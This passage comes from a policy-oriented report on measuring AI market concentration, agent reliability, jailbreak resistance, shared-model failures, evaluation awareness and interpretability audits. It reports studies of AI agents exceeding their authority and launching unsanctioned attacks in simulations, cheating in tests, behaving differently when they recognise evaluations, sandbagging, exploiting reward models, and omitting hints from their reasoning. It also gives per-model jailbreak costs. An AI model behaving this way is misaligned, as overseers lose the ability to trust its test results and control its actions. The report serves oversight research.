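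These numbers look more precise than they are. The packaging score, for example, is the square of one analyst firm's estimate of TSMC's share, 90%. But if the true share were 80%, the HHI would still be at least 6,400. The ranking of the least concentrated layers is less certain. If we use Counterpoint's revenue figure instead of the OpenRouter figure, models become more concentrated than cloud computing and about as concentrated as chip design software. Akimitsu's claim that the public debate focuses on the least concentrated layer would then be wrong, although hardware from memory onwards would still be far more concentrated than models.

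For raw materials, Akimitsu calculated the HHI from countries' shares instead of firms'. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, which gives an HHI of 9,804. Gallium makes up so little of a chip's cost that even a large rise in its price would barely make chips more expensive. The danger is that the supply stops altogether, and China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

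The HHI also doesn't show how easily other producers could enter. Akimitsu compared where minerals lie with where companies refine them and found that refining is always more concentrated. China has 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the world's cobalt. Other countries could build refineries, though this would take years and an established producer could undercut them in the meantime.

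Some bottlenecks have no dominant firm, so market shares don't measure them. For example, a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, which limits who can build data centres.

### Who owns the computing power and who uses it

Measuring who owns computing power is a good way to look for control over AI because every developer needs it and chips are easier to measure than influence. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Another Epoch AI summary of the same data puts their share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The level is therefore uncertain by several percentage points, but both summaries show that ownership became more concentrated. These are still the latest ownership estimates.

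Epoch AI combines chipmakers' disclosures with analysts' estimates and media reports, and converts different chips into a common unit, the Nvidia H100, based on their peak speed. It leaves out chips smuggled into China. It assigns rented computing power to the cloud company that owns the chips, so by this measure OpenAI and Anthropic own very little, although they are among the largest users.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives separate estimates of chip use. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges are wide, with Google DeepMind's running from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Together the five used about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's best guess in May was that about 16 million were in operation worldwide,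 which would put the five developers' share at 38%. That guess assumes chips took one quarter to install. If they took two, only about 12 million were running, and the share is about half.

Use is therefore less concentrated than ownership, but this may not last. In a simple illustrative calculation by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power between them and quadruple their own every year, while the world total triples. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Epoch AI calls this calculation naive, and the two companies would run into the limits of chip production before reaching that share.

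A developer that rents a data centre decides what its models do, but the owner can raise the rent or give the space to someone else. Sometimes the owner is also a competitor. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI, which develops the rival Grok models, up to $15 billion a year to rent one entire data centre and part of another.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models spread control in a way that revenue and ownership data don't capture. Neither Counterpoint's figures nor OpenRouter's include copies that people run on their own machines, so nobody has a reliable figure for the open-weight share of all AI use. The highest available figure, from Akimitsu, is that Chinese open-weight models made up 66% of OpenRouter activity in July 2026, but OpenRouter data probably overstate their share of all AI use.

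Longpre and colleagues studied who makes the open models that people download. They analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, between June 2020 and August 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40–60% of downloads. Unaffiliated individuals and online communities later took much of their share, and then Chinese companies' share began to grow. Among models released in the last year of the study, Chinese developers had 17% of downloads, American developers 16% and unaffiliated users 34%.

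Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Some software automatically downloads an old model every time it runs a test, so Longpre and colleagues counted only downloads within a year of a model's release. They also had to decide whom to credit for downloads of adapted versions. The most popular source of recent models was a community that mainly repackages other developers' work. Crediting each repackager separately makes the market look more dispersed than crediting the original developers does, because many versions come from the same few models.

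The lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones also matters, because it indicates how long new capabilities stay under a few companies' control. Epoch AI found that this lag averaged four months between January and May 2026 on its composite index of general ability. The gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that it had widened slightly since October 2025.

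The lag varies with the skill and the test. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. The UK's AISI had found four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Public tests may therefore understate the lag. All these figures compare released models, so they leave out closed models that companies keep for themselves.

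A short lag doesn't give everyone equal control, because a small firm can download a model that is four months behind and still be unable to afford the chips to run it.

### A map of ties between companies

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to record the links between companies, which market shares don't show. Starting from 36 developers of large models, they collected more than 13,000 public documents, mostly news and company announcements. They then used a language model to pick out investments, sales, partnerships and other ties from November 2022 to October 2026.

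They then calculated concentration using each company's share of ties instead of its market share. The best-connected 10% of 3,677 companies had 80% of the ties, and the Gini was 0.835. The HHI was only 0.020 (200 on the usual scale), equivalent to 51 equal companies. Ties involving chips and computing power were the most concentrated, equivalent to 18 equal companies.

The Gini, the share of the top 10% and 1/HHI have all trended upward since late 2022. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration has risen, but 1/HHI is the equivalent number of equal companies, so a rise in it means less concentration. All three measures can rise together if many small companies join the network, as in the example of the 96 newcomers. Their arrival raises the Gini even if the leaders gain nothing. It can also raise the share of the top 10%, because 10% of a larger network is more companies. The map therefore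 shows that there are more companies with few ties, but not that the largest companies have increased their lead.

A count of ties also treats a small partnership much like a multibillion-dollar investment. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration. Their search started from the big developers, so it was bound to find many ties to them. The documents also sometimes conflict. In February 2026, reports of Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI ranged from about $20 billion to $100 billion.

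The map is more useful for tracing particular dependencies than for judging overall concentration. Cen and colleagues used an algorithm to group companies that share many partners, then counted each company's links outside its own group. For chips and computing power, Nvidia had 165 such links and AMD, in second place, had 48. If Nvidia stopped deliveries, the effects would spread to many groups of companies that otherwise have few links to each other.

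### Owners, suppliers and states

Investments like those on the map may make competing developers less independent. Microsoft and OpenAI had an investment tie in all 48 months that Cen and colleagues covered, and Anthropic and Google had one in 40. When two firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the HHI rises by 2*ab*. Treating OpenAI and Microsoft as one firm would add about 420 to Counterpoint's revenue HHI, and doing the same for Anthropic and Google would add about 760. Together, these changes would raise the HHI from 2,075 to about 3,250, close to that of a market split equally among three firms.

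Neither figure is right. The partners sell competing products, and an investor without a majority can't simply give orders. But *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to measure power, explains that investors can have influence without a majority. One way is through a chain of holdings. If a company owns 51% of a second company, which owns 51% of a third, it can control the third with an effective stake of only 26%.

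Some AI companies also sell to firms that they or their partners finance. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Emirati company that helped found the investment firm MGX. MGX invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. Each deal may make business sense, but if much of a company's revenue comes from such firms, its market share is weaker evidence that independent customers want the product.

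Companies with no financial ties can still depend on the same supplier. Suppose ten firms each sell 10% of a country's recruitment software, for an HHI of 1,000. If eight of them run on one developer's model and two on another's, the HHI by underlying model is 6,800. A regulator could publish both numbers, the first to show how much choice of vendor employers have and the second to show the risk that many vendors fail together. To calculate the second, it would have to make vendors disclose whose model they use. The same method works for hardware suppliers. Google designs many of its own chips, and Epoch AI finds that these account for its lead in computing power, so Google relies less on Nvidia than its rivals do.

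Governments can also control companies that look independent. Akimitsu puts the HHI for the production of leading models at about 490 by developer but about 5,540 by country, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese. The country figure covers only 23 models from the first seven months of 2026, but the two countries alone contributed about 4,000 points to the index in 2025, when Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 leading models and American ones released 68. A government can use its control over companies to allow or block sales. At the end of 2025, ByteDance planned to spend $14 billion on Nvidia chips the following year, provided that Nvidia was allowed to sell them to China.

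Concentration differs from market power, which is the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing customers. A firm with 60% of sales may have little power if new competitors can enter easily or its customers are large enough to bargain. It may also have won its share by being better. Evidence of market power would come from prices, profit margins and what happens when customers try to leave. A ministry that buys AI could record how long it takes, and how much it costs, to move a service to another supplier.

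### When influence passes to AI systems

All these measures are meant to show how many people share control, and they assume that people run the companies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers how people in general could lose influence to AI systems. A market of a thousand equal firms has an HHI of 10, and it would still be 10 if every firm let AI systems choose its staff, suppliers and investments, even though people would have less control.

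They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Workers have received about 60% of American GDP for more than a century, so they have money to spend, and they can also strike. States that rely on taxes from their citizens' work have a reason to keep those citizens content. If AI does most of the work, these reasons weaken, even if no AI system seeks power. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. A government could tax AI and share out the proceeds, but people would then rely on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

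The crucial step in this forecast is uncertain because shareholders, courts and voters would keep their formal powers and might use them to insist on human control. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies enriched by AI would have the means and motive to lobby against such limits, and that AI-run processes could become too fast and complex for people to supervise.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that would show whether the process had begun. For the economy, these include AI's share of GDP, as distinct from labour's and capital's, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest tracking how much widely consumed content comes mainly from AI, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI systems are. For politics, they suggest tracking AI's role in courts, policymaking and security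 services, and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand the law. They also want to know how AI takes part in activities that turn one kind of power into another, such as lobbying.

Few of these measures are ready to use. Statisticians already publish labour's share of GDP, but to calculate AI's share they would need a rule for dividing output between an employee and the AI assistant they work with. Laws were growing more complex long before AI could draft them, so rising complexity alone doesn't show AI's influence. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, or at what point the loss of influence would become critical.

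A manager who signs whatever the software recommends is still formally in charge, so a survey that asks who makes a company's decisions would miss the software's influence. An auditor could count how often managers reject a recommendation, but a low number might only mean that the recommendations are good. A better test would be to insert some clearly wrong recommendations and see how many the managers catch.

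## Laboratory tests of robustness

Researchers test the robustness of AI systems by creating a difficulty on purpose and counting the failures, much as one might slip wrong recommendations to a manager to see how many get through. Robustness needs different tests at different levels, because a system that does ordinary work dependably may still fail when someone tries to misuse it, and a society that uses a few models for everything may be fragile even if each model does well in its own tests.

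### Reliability in ordinary use

Most tests of AI agents report accuracy, the share of tasks that an agent completes. If attempts are independent, an agent with 90% accuracy has only a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. To have a 90% chance of doing so, it would need to succeed 98.7% of the time.

Now suppose another agent always completes the same nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth. Its accuracy is also 90%, but it has a 90% chance of completing a randomly chosen task eight times in a row, and staff can learn which tasks to keep for themselves.

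To tell such agents apart, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency means behaving the same way when nothing has changed. Robustness, in the paper's narrower sense, means coping when conditions change. Predictability means the agent can predict when it is likely to fail, and safety means its failures do limited harm. The paper defines twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores better.

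| Dimension | Metric | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)² |
| | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in how often each action occurs |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | e^(−*v*) |
| Robustness | Faults | *A*(faults) / *A*(normal), at most 1 |
| | Environment | *A*(changed formats) / *A*(normal), at most 1 |
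| | Prompts | *A*(reworded instructions) / *A*(normal), at most 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate |
| | Discrimination | share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| | Brier score | 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)² |
| Safety | Compliance | share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 − average severity of the tasks in which it broke one |

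Here *p* is the share of runs of a task that succeed, and *A* is accuracy under the conditions in brackets. The agent's stated confidence is *c*, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The standard deviation of a resource, such as cost or time, divided by its mean and then averaged over the resources, is *v*. Severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high.

An agent that approves the same refund request on three attempts out of five has an outcome consistency of (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04, for that task. The agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores 0.64, and the one that always fails the same tenth of its tasks and passes the rest scores 1.

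The two action metrics compare the routes an agent takes, which matter to an auditor who has to check its work. Rabanser and colleagues accept that varied routes can be good in creative work and suggest omitting these metrics for such work. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% when someone rewords its instructions scores 0.9 for robustness.

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to check. The Brier score reflects both qualities.

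The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources, robustness is the average of its three metrics, and predictability is just the Brier score. Safety has a separate score:

Safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity score)

An agent that breaks a rule in 5% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.975 for safety. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall average because averaging would hide rare disasters.

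They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions five ways, made the agent's tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of its data, and asked it afterwards how confident it was. They used a language model to judge whether the agent had broken any rules.

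Over those 24 months the models became substantially more accurate, but overall reliability rose only a little, moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was making wrong charges and refunds. Outcome consistency stayed low. Most models handled broken tools and altered data formats well, but many did worse when an instruction was merely reworded.

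The flat trend in the overall score is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics. An agent that fails every task every time also has perfect outcome consistency, so it can become less consistent as it improves to solving half its tasks. This may partly explain why small models were often as consistent as large ones, although Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

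The low consistency of the best current models is more worrying because the test made high scores easier to get. With only five attempts per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would score 0.2 on average, rather than 0. The researchers also used the least random output setting where they could, but a business that wants the highest accuracy may need a different one.

The tests can be faulty. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answers in the marking key, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks made the agents look more accurate and better calibrated, because a confident, correct agent looks overconfident when the key is wrong. But with only 26 tasks, each one accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy.

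An agent that is always right is also consistent, so high enough accuracy would make it reliable. Rabanser and colleagues argue that models are far from always right on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder ones. That is true of benchmarks, but a benefits office doesn't have to give its agent the hardest tasks available. It should measure reliability on its own routine work, where accuracy may already be close enough to 100% to make the agent consistent.

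How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether anyone checks its work. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can still save a programmer time if the programmer reviews every suggestion. If the same agent pays out refunds with nobody watching, each failure reaches a customer.

### Resistance to deliberate misuse

Testers can estimate how often accidental faults occur. But an attacker keeps trying until something works, so a model that refuses 99% of dangerous requests may still be easy to misuse. Testers therefore measure how much effort an attack takes.

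Staff at the AI Security Institute attack AI models and record how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards that works for a wide range of malicious requests. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. For requests about biological weapons and similar misuse, the expert needed 10 minutes with the earlier model and more than seven hours with the later one, about 40 times as long.

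The improvement was uneven. For two other recent models, from different developers, the time needed to get past the safeguards on biological misuse differed more than tenfold, and the weaker model took about 30 minutes. In one model, an expert took five hours to get past the safeguards on biological misuse but 10 minutes for another kind of malicious request. AISI suggests that a company can more easily block a subject with few legitimate uses, because it turns away fewer honest users. Reports of expert time should also give the share of legitimate requests that the model refuses, since a model that refused everything would be impossible to jailbreak.

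More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. This is fairly good news for governments, which can press companies to make more effort without waiting for better models.

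AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than the seven hours experts needed. Success in the test also means only that the model complied, and its answer might be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. The 10-minute attack was quick because the weakness was already public. If someone publishes the method that took seven hours to find, other attackers may be able to use it within minutes, until the company fixes the weakness. The time experts need can therefore change after the test, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

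By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so strong safeguards delay misuse rather than rule it out. During the delay, a health ministry can stock vaccines or a bank can repair its software before criminals gain cheap access to the capabilities the safeguards restrict.

In 2026 AISI's testers got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot after about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The 2025 figure was slightly longer, at seven hours, but it was for biology, which companies defend best. Six hours for hacking may well be progress, since one model in the 2025 report lasted 10 minutes outside biology, but confirming this would require testing the same category in both models.

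Expert hours may also be becoming outdated as a measure of effort. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software searches for the jailbreaks, the money spent is a more natural measure than time.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, measures robustness by how much money an attack would take. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models under identical conditions. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimated what an attacker using their software would spend to find one. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 across all the domains tested and $24 in cybersecurity alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. The researchers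 found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

These estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of successful attacks about tenfold. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, and warns that having no known jailbreak doesn't certify a model as secure. The warning was justified, because AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. As with the rule of three for rare harms, a report that no jailbreak was found has to state how hard the testers looked.

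An attacker whom one model refuses can try another. If three of four equally capable models would cost $14,000 each to break, but the fourth would cost $58, the attacker needs only $58 to get the same help. A government that wants to know how exposed its population is should therefore look at the cheapest attack on any sufficiently capable model that people can easily reach, including open-weight ones, rather than the average, which would be misleading. The spread between companies shows how much the laggards could improve by using defences that their competitors already run.

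### Societies that rely on a few models

In farming, a monoculture is a single crop grown over a wide area, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest. An algorithmic monoculture is a society in which many organisations make decisions with the same model or very similar ones. The danger depends on how often the products fail on the same cases, which can't be measured by testing each product separately.

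Take two employers whose software wrongly rejects 5% of suitable applicants. If the errors are independent, both reject the same person 0.05² of the time, or 0.25%. In general, when two systems each fail with probability *p* and their failures have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both fail is:

P(both fail) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.05 and an illustrative correlation of 0.6, this is 0.0025 + 0.0285, or 3.1%. Out of 100,000 suitable people who apply to both employers, 3,100 are wrongly rejected by both, compared with 250 if the errors were independent. If the first employer wrongly rejects someone, the chance that the second does too is 62%, rather than 5%.

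The software makes 10,000 wrongful rejections whether or not its errors are correlated, so its accuracy is the same. Correlation reduces the number of people wrongly rejected at least once from 9,750 to 6,900, but the same people are rejected repeatedly and may be left with no job at all.

Correlation does more damage when one system is supposed to catch the other's mistakes. A hospital might buy a second AI system to check the first one's reading of scans and expect both to miss a tumour in 0.25% of cases. Engineers routinely multiply the failure rates of independent parts, but Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) warn in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that this calculation is invalid for agents running on the same model. They cite recent experiments in which such agents showed a strong tendency to fail together.

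In some of the experiments that Pan and colleagues review, one agent delegated work to others, which delegated it further. Agents overstepped their authority more often as the chain grew longer, even when the chain completed more tasks, so a ministry that tracked only completed tasks would have missed the problem.

Shared models also make bad days worse. Suppose that 100 hospitals each use an AI system that is down on 5% of days. On an average day five hospitals have no system, whether or not the failures are related. The variance of the number of failures among *n* hospitals is:

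*np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

If failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 2 hospitals, so a day with 15 failures would be extremely rare. A correlation of 0.6 between every pair of hospitals raises the standard deviation to about 17, so emergency planners have to prepare for days when dozens of hospitals lose their systems at once.

Regulators can measure shared errors quite cheaply by giving two products the same 1,000 cases with known answers and comparing the mistakes. If each product gets 50 wrong, they would share two or three mistakes on average if their errors were independent, and 31 if the errors had a correlation of 0.6. That difference is large enough to see in a single test. But regulators need the results for each case, and companies usually publish averages.

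The cause of a shared mistake is harder to establish. Two products may rent the same model, or their developers may have trained different models on similar data. The case may also be difficult, as when two systems with nothing in common both misread a blurred scan. Counting the vendors that rent each underlying model, as with recruitment software, therefore only shows where to look first.

Diversity reduces accuracy if the shared model is the best one. Suppose that the best screening model wrongly rejects 2% of suitable applicants and its rivals reject 5%. If two employers both use the best model and it gives each applicant the same result both times, 2% of suitable applicants lose both chances. If the employers use two rivals whose errors are independent, only 0.25% do, but each employer turns away more than twice as many good candidates. An applicant who needs only one job may therefore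 prefer that employers use the two rivals, while an employer will prefer the best model. Patients who get only one diagnostic reading would also prefer the best model.

### Do test results carry over to real use?

A test result applies only to the system and conditions tested. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use and documented evidence. They also argue that the evidence expires when the model, its instructions, its tools or its source documents change. A hospital's contract with its vendor should therefore require notice of such changes, and the hospital should repeat the affected tests.

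Standard tests limit the computing power an agent can use, and AISI found that raising this limit changes both how capable a model seems and how fast the leading models appear to be improving. AISI also found agents cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability, so testers who read only the scores can mistake cheating for skill.

Two tests of the same behaviour can rank models in opposite orders. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the AI Security Institute tested in simulation whether it would attack targets without authorisation, as other models had done in real incidents. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the new model did this more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But in OpenAI's own test, described in *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6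 Astra never did.

Both results can be right, because the scenarios differed. OpenAI gave the models a difficult or impossible task and had designed its test in response to one of the incidents. A model may have learned to avoid that kind of situation without learning to stay within its authority elsewhere. A minister who saw only one of the tests would think either that the problem had gone away (OpenAI's) or that it was getting worse (AISI's). The disagreement is a reason to have the model tested by at least one organisation that doesn't sell it.

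Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name and worked out who one of the human operators was. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models do. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), reports increased signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised it was being evaluated (reviewed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Two months earlier, in the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had listed this awareness as one of the limits on what its alignment tests show.

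One concern is that a model will behave well in tests and badly afterwards. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the blogger peralice (2026), gives some evidence for this. In the experiment, Claude models were given a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same statement made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it). Fable 5.2 also cheated much less than other models across a set of such traps, yet it still exploited the flaws in an ordinary programming test. Its good record on the traps may therefore partly reflect skill at spotting them. The work took only a couple of days, the large drop comes from a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

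In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared safety tests with similar situations in real use, where an agent on a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. They found a gap in the other direction, with all six models doing worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. For example, an agent might decide that the testers want to see persistence, and push past a warning that it would have obeyed in real use.

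Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying only that a test was under way made no significant difference to scores. Naming the correct purpose raised them substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered them. This fits the result for Fable 5.2, where the added line strongly hinted at the benchmark's purpose by saying that it measured behaviour. A model's guess about what the testers want seems to matter more than being told that it is in a test.

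So a poor score can be as misleading as a good one, and officials can't correct for test recognition by assuming that every model is worse than it looks. They need measurements of the gap between each model's behaviour in tests and in real work, which OpenAI has begun to make. Usually only a company or a large customer can make that comparison, because it requires records of what agents did in real work.

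A model could also hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI's 2025 report said some models could do this when told to, and that it had no evidence of any model attempting it unprompted. AISI has tried to detect sandbagging by reading what models write and by examining their internal activity. It warns that these methods may work less well on more capable models.

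Public bodies can make their own tests harder to recognise. A tax office could mix a few invented cases, with known answers, into the real ones that its agent handles each week. The agent would have its usual tools and instructions, and few clues that a particular case was invented. This would work for common errors in routine cases, but not for testing whether an agent will attack another organisation's computers, because nobody can safely give it the chance in a live system.

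## Interpretability tests and disclosure scores

A tax office that mixes invented cases into its AI agent's work can learn how often the agent goes wrong, but not why. The office needs to know why in order to predict which other cases will go wrong, and a taxpayer needs to know in order to contest a decision. Researchers have devised several tests of whether people can find the real reason for a model's behaviour. The tests don't share a unit, so nobody can say that one model is 40% interpretable and another 60%.

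### Why there is no agreed unit

Evaluators can check a model's answers against known correct ones, but they rarely know the correct explanation for an answer. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and cites the applicant's low income. That is a sensible reason, but the model may have responded to the postcode instead, and its developers can't look up which factor led to the rejection.

Any score would also depend on who is examining the model and what they want to know. An engineer with full access to it may be able to explain why it mistranslates a word, while the customer who received the translation can't. The same engineer may not know why the model flatters people. Even someone who could explain a thousand of a model's behaviours couldn't say what percentage of the total that was, because nobody has a complete list.

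Researchers therefore test narrower claims, in situations where they know the right explanation or can check what it predicts.

### Altering the parts of an explanation

A correct explanation should predict what happens when someone changes one of the parts it refers to. If a mechanic correctly blames the battery for a car that won't start, the car should start with a new battery.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a test of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, older model. The researchers wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each, and the model got all of them right. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. They then examined the model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that seem to correspond to concepts. Features that detect harm interacted with a feature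 associated with refusal, and this kept the model from attending to the correct answer. When the researchers turned down the refusal feature alone, accuracy rose to 93%.

Changing that one feature restored about 87% of the lost accuracy ((93 − 48.1) / (100 − 48.1) = 0.87). This ratio is a reasonable measure of how well people understand a single behaviour. But turning down refusal might make a model answer almost anything, so the result is stronger evidence that refusal was involved than that the harm-detecting features triggered it as described. A stricter test would also change features that should be irrelevant according to the explanation and check that accuracy stays the same. Anthropic asks readers to treat such updates like preliminary results shared by a colleague at a lab meeting.

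A feature can also accompany a behaviour without causing it. Finding a feature that is active whenever a model discusses fraud doesn't show that the feature affects what the model does. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing the feature will change behaviour.

Other tools translate a model's internal activity into words, and researchers can test them on tasks with a known middle step. For example, to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model may first have to identify Texas, so a good tool should show "Texas" before the model writes "Austin". According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for October 2026, a new tool, the J++ lens, found intermediate steps more reliably than two earlier ones. The lens's developers chose the tests, and a tool that finds the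 expected steps may still miss others.

### Finding a planted flaw

Regulators mostly want to know whether an auditor would notice that something was wrong with a model. Researchers can measure this by training a model to have a hidden flaw and asking auditors to find it. Comparing the success rates of auditors with and without interpretability tools shows what the tools add.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit supposed errors in the software that scores AI answers during training. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that the software rated chocolate highly. Three teams with access to the model's internals and training data all discovered its objective. A fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not. This is weaker evidence for the value of access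 than it seems, because if access made no difference and one team in four was going to fail anyway, there was a 25% chance that it would be the one without access. The successful teams could also search the training data, so their success can't be attributed to the interpretability tools alone.

AI agents do worse at auditing the same model. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic reported that an agent with interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13% of its investigations. Pooling findings from many parallel investigations raised this to 42%.

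Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *AuditBench*, using 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour. Tools that read a model's internals sometimes helped their auditing agent, but the agent did best with tools that generated many varied prompts for the model. Some tools that worked well on their own failed to help the agent, perhaps because it couldn't use their output effectively.

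In December 2025 AISI published the results of a similar game with ten methods for detecting sandbagging. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and the auditors couldn't reliably tell which ones. Training a model briefly on a correct demonstration recovered the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, which would make them look as if they were.

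These success rates determine how reassuring a clean audit should be. Suppose that one model in ten has a serious hidden flaw and that auditors never raise a false alarm. A clean report lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 2% if auditors find 80% of flaws, but only to about 9% if they find 13%. A success rate measured on flaws that researchers planted may not apply to real audits, because flaws that arise by accident may be harder or easier to find.

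### What written reasoning leaves out

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text (the chain of thought) can leave out what drove the answer. To check, researchers can ask a question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a note that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably changed its answer, and an accurate account would mention it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran this test for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. Both models are long out of date, but the test still works on new ones.

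Failing to mention a hint isn't always serious, since a model can copy an answer without writing out any reasoning. METR, an independent evaluator, argued in August 2025 that written reasoning is much more informative when the task is hard. When it made the hints complicated enough that models had to work to use them, the models' reasoning nearly always showed that they had used them. A monitor should therefore learn most from written reasoning on tasks that a model couldn't do without it.

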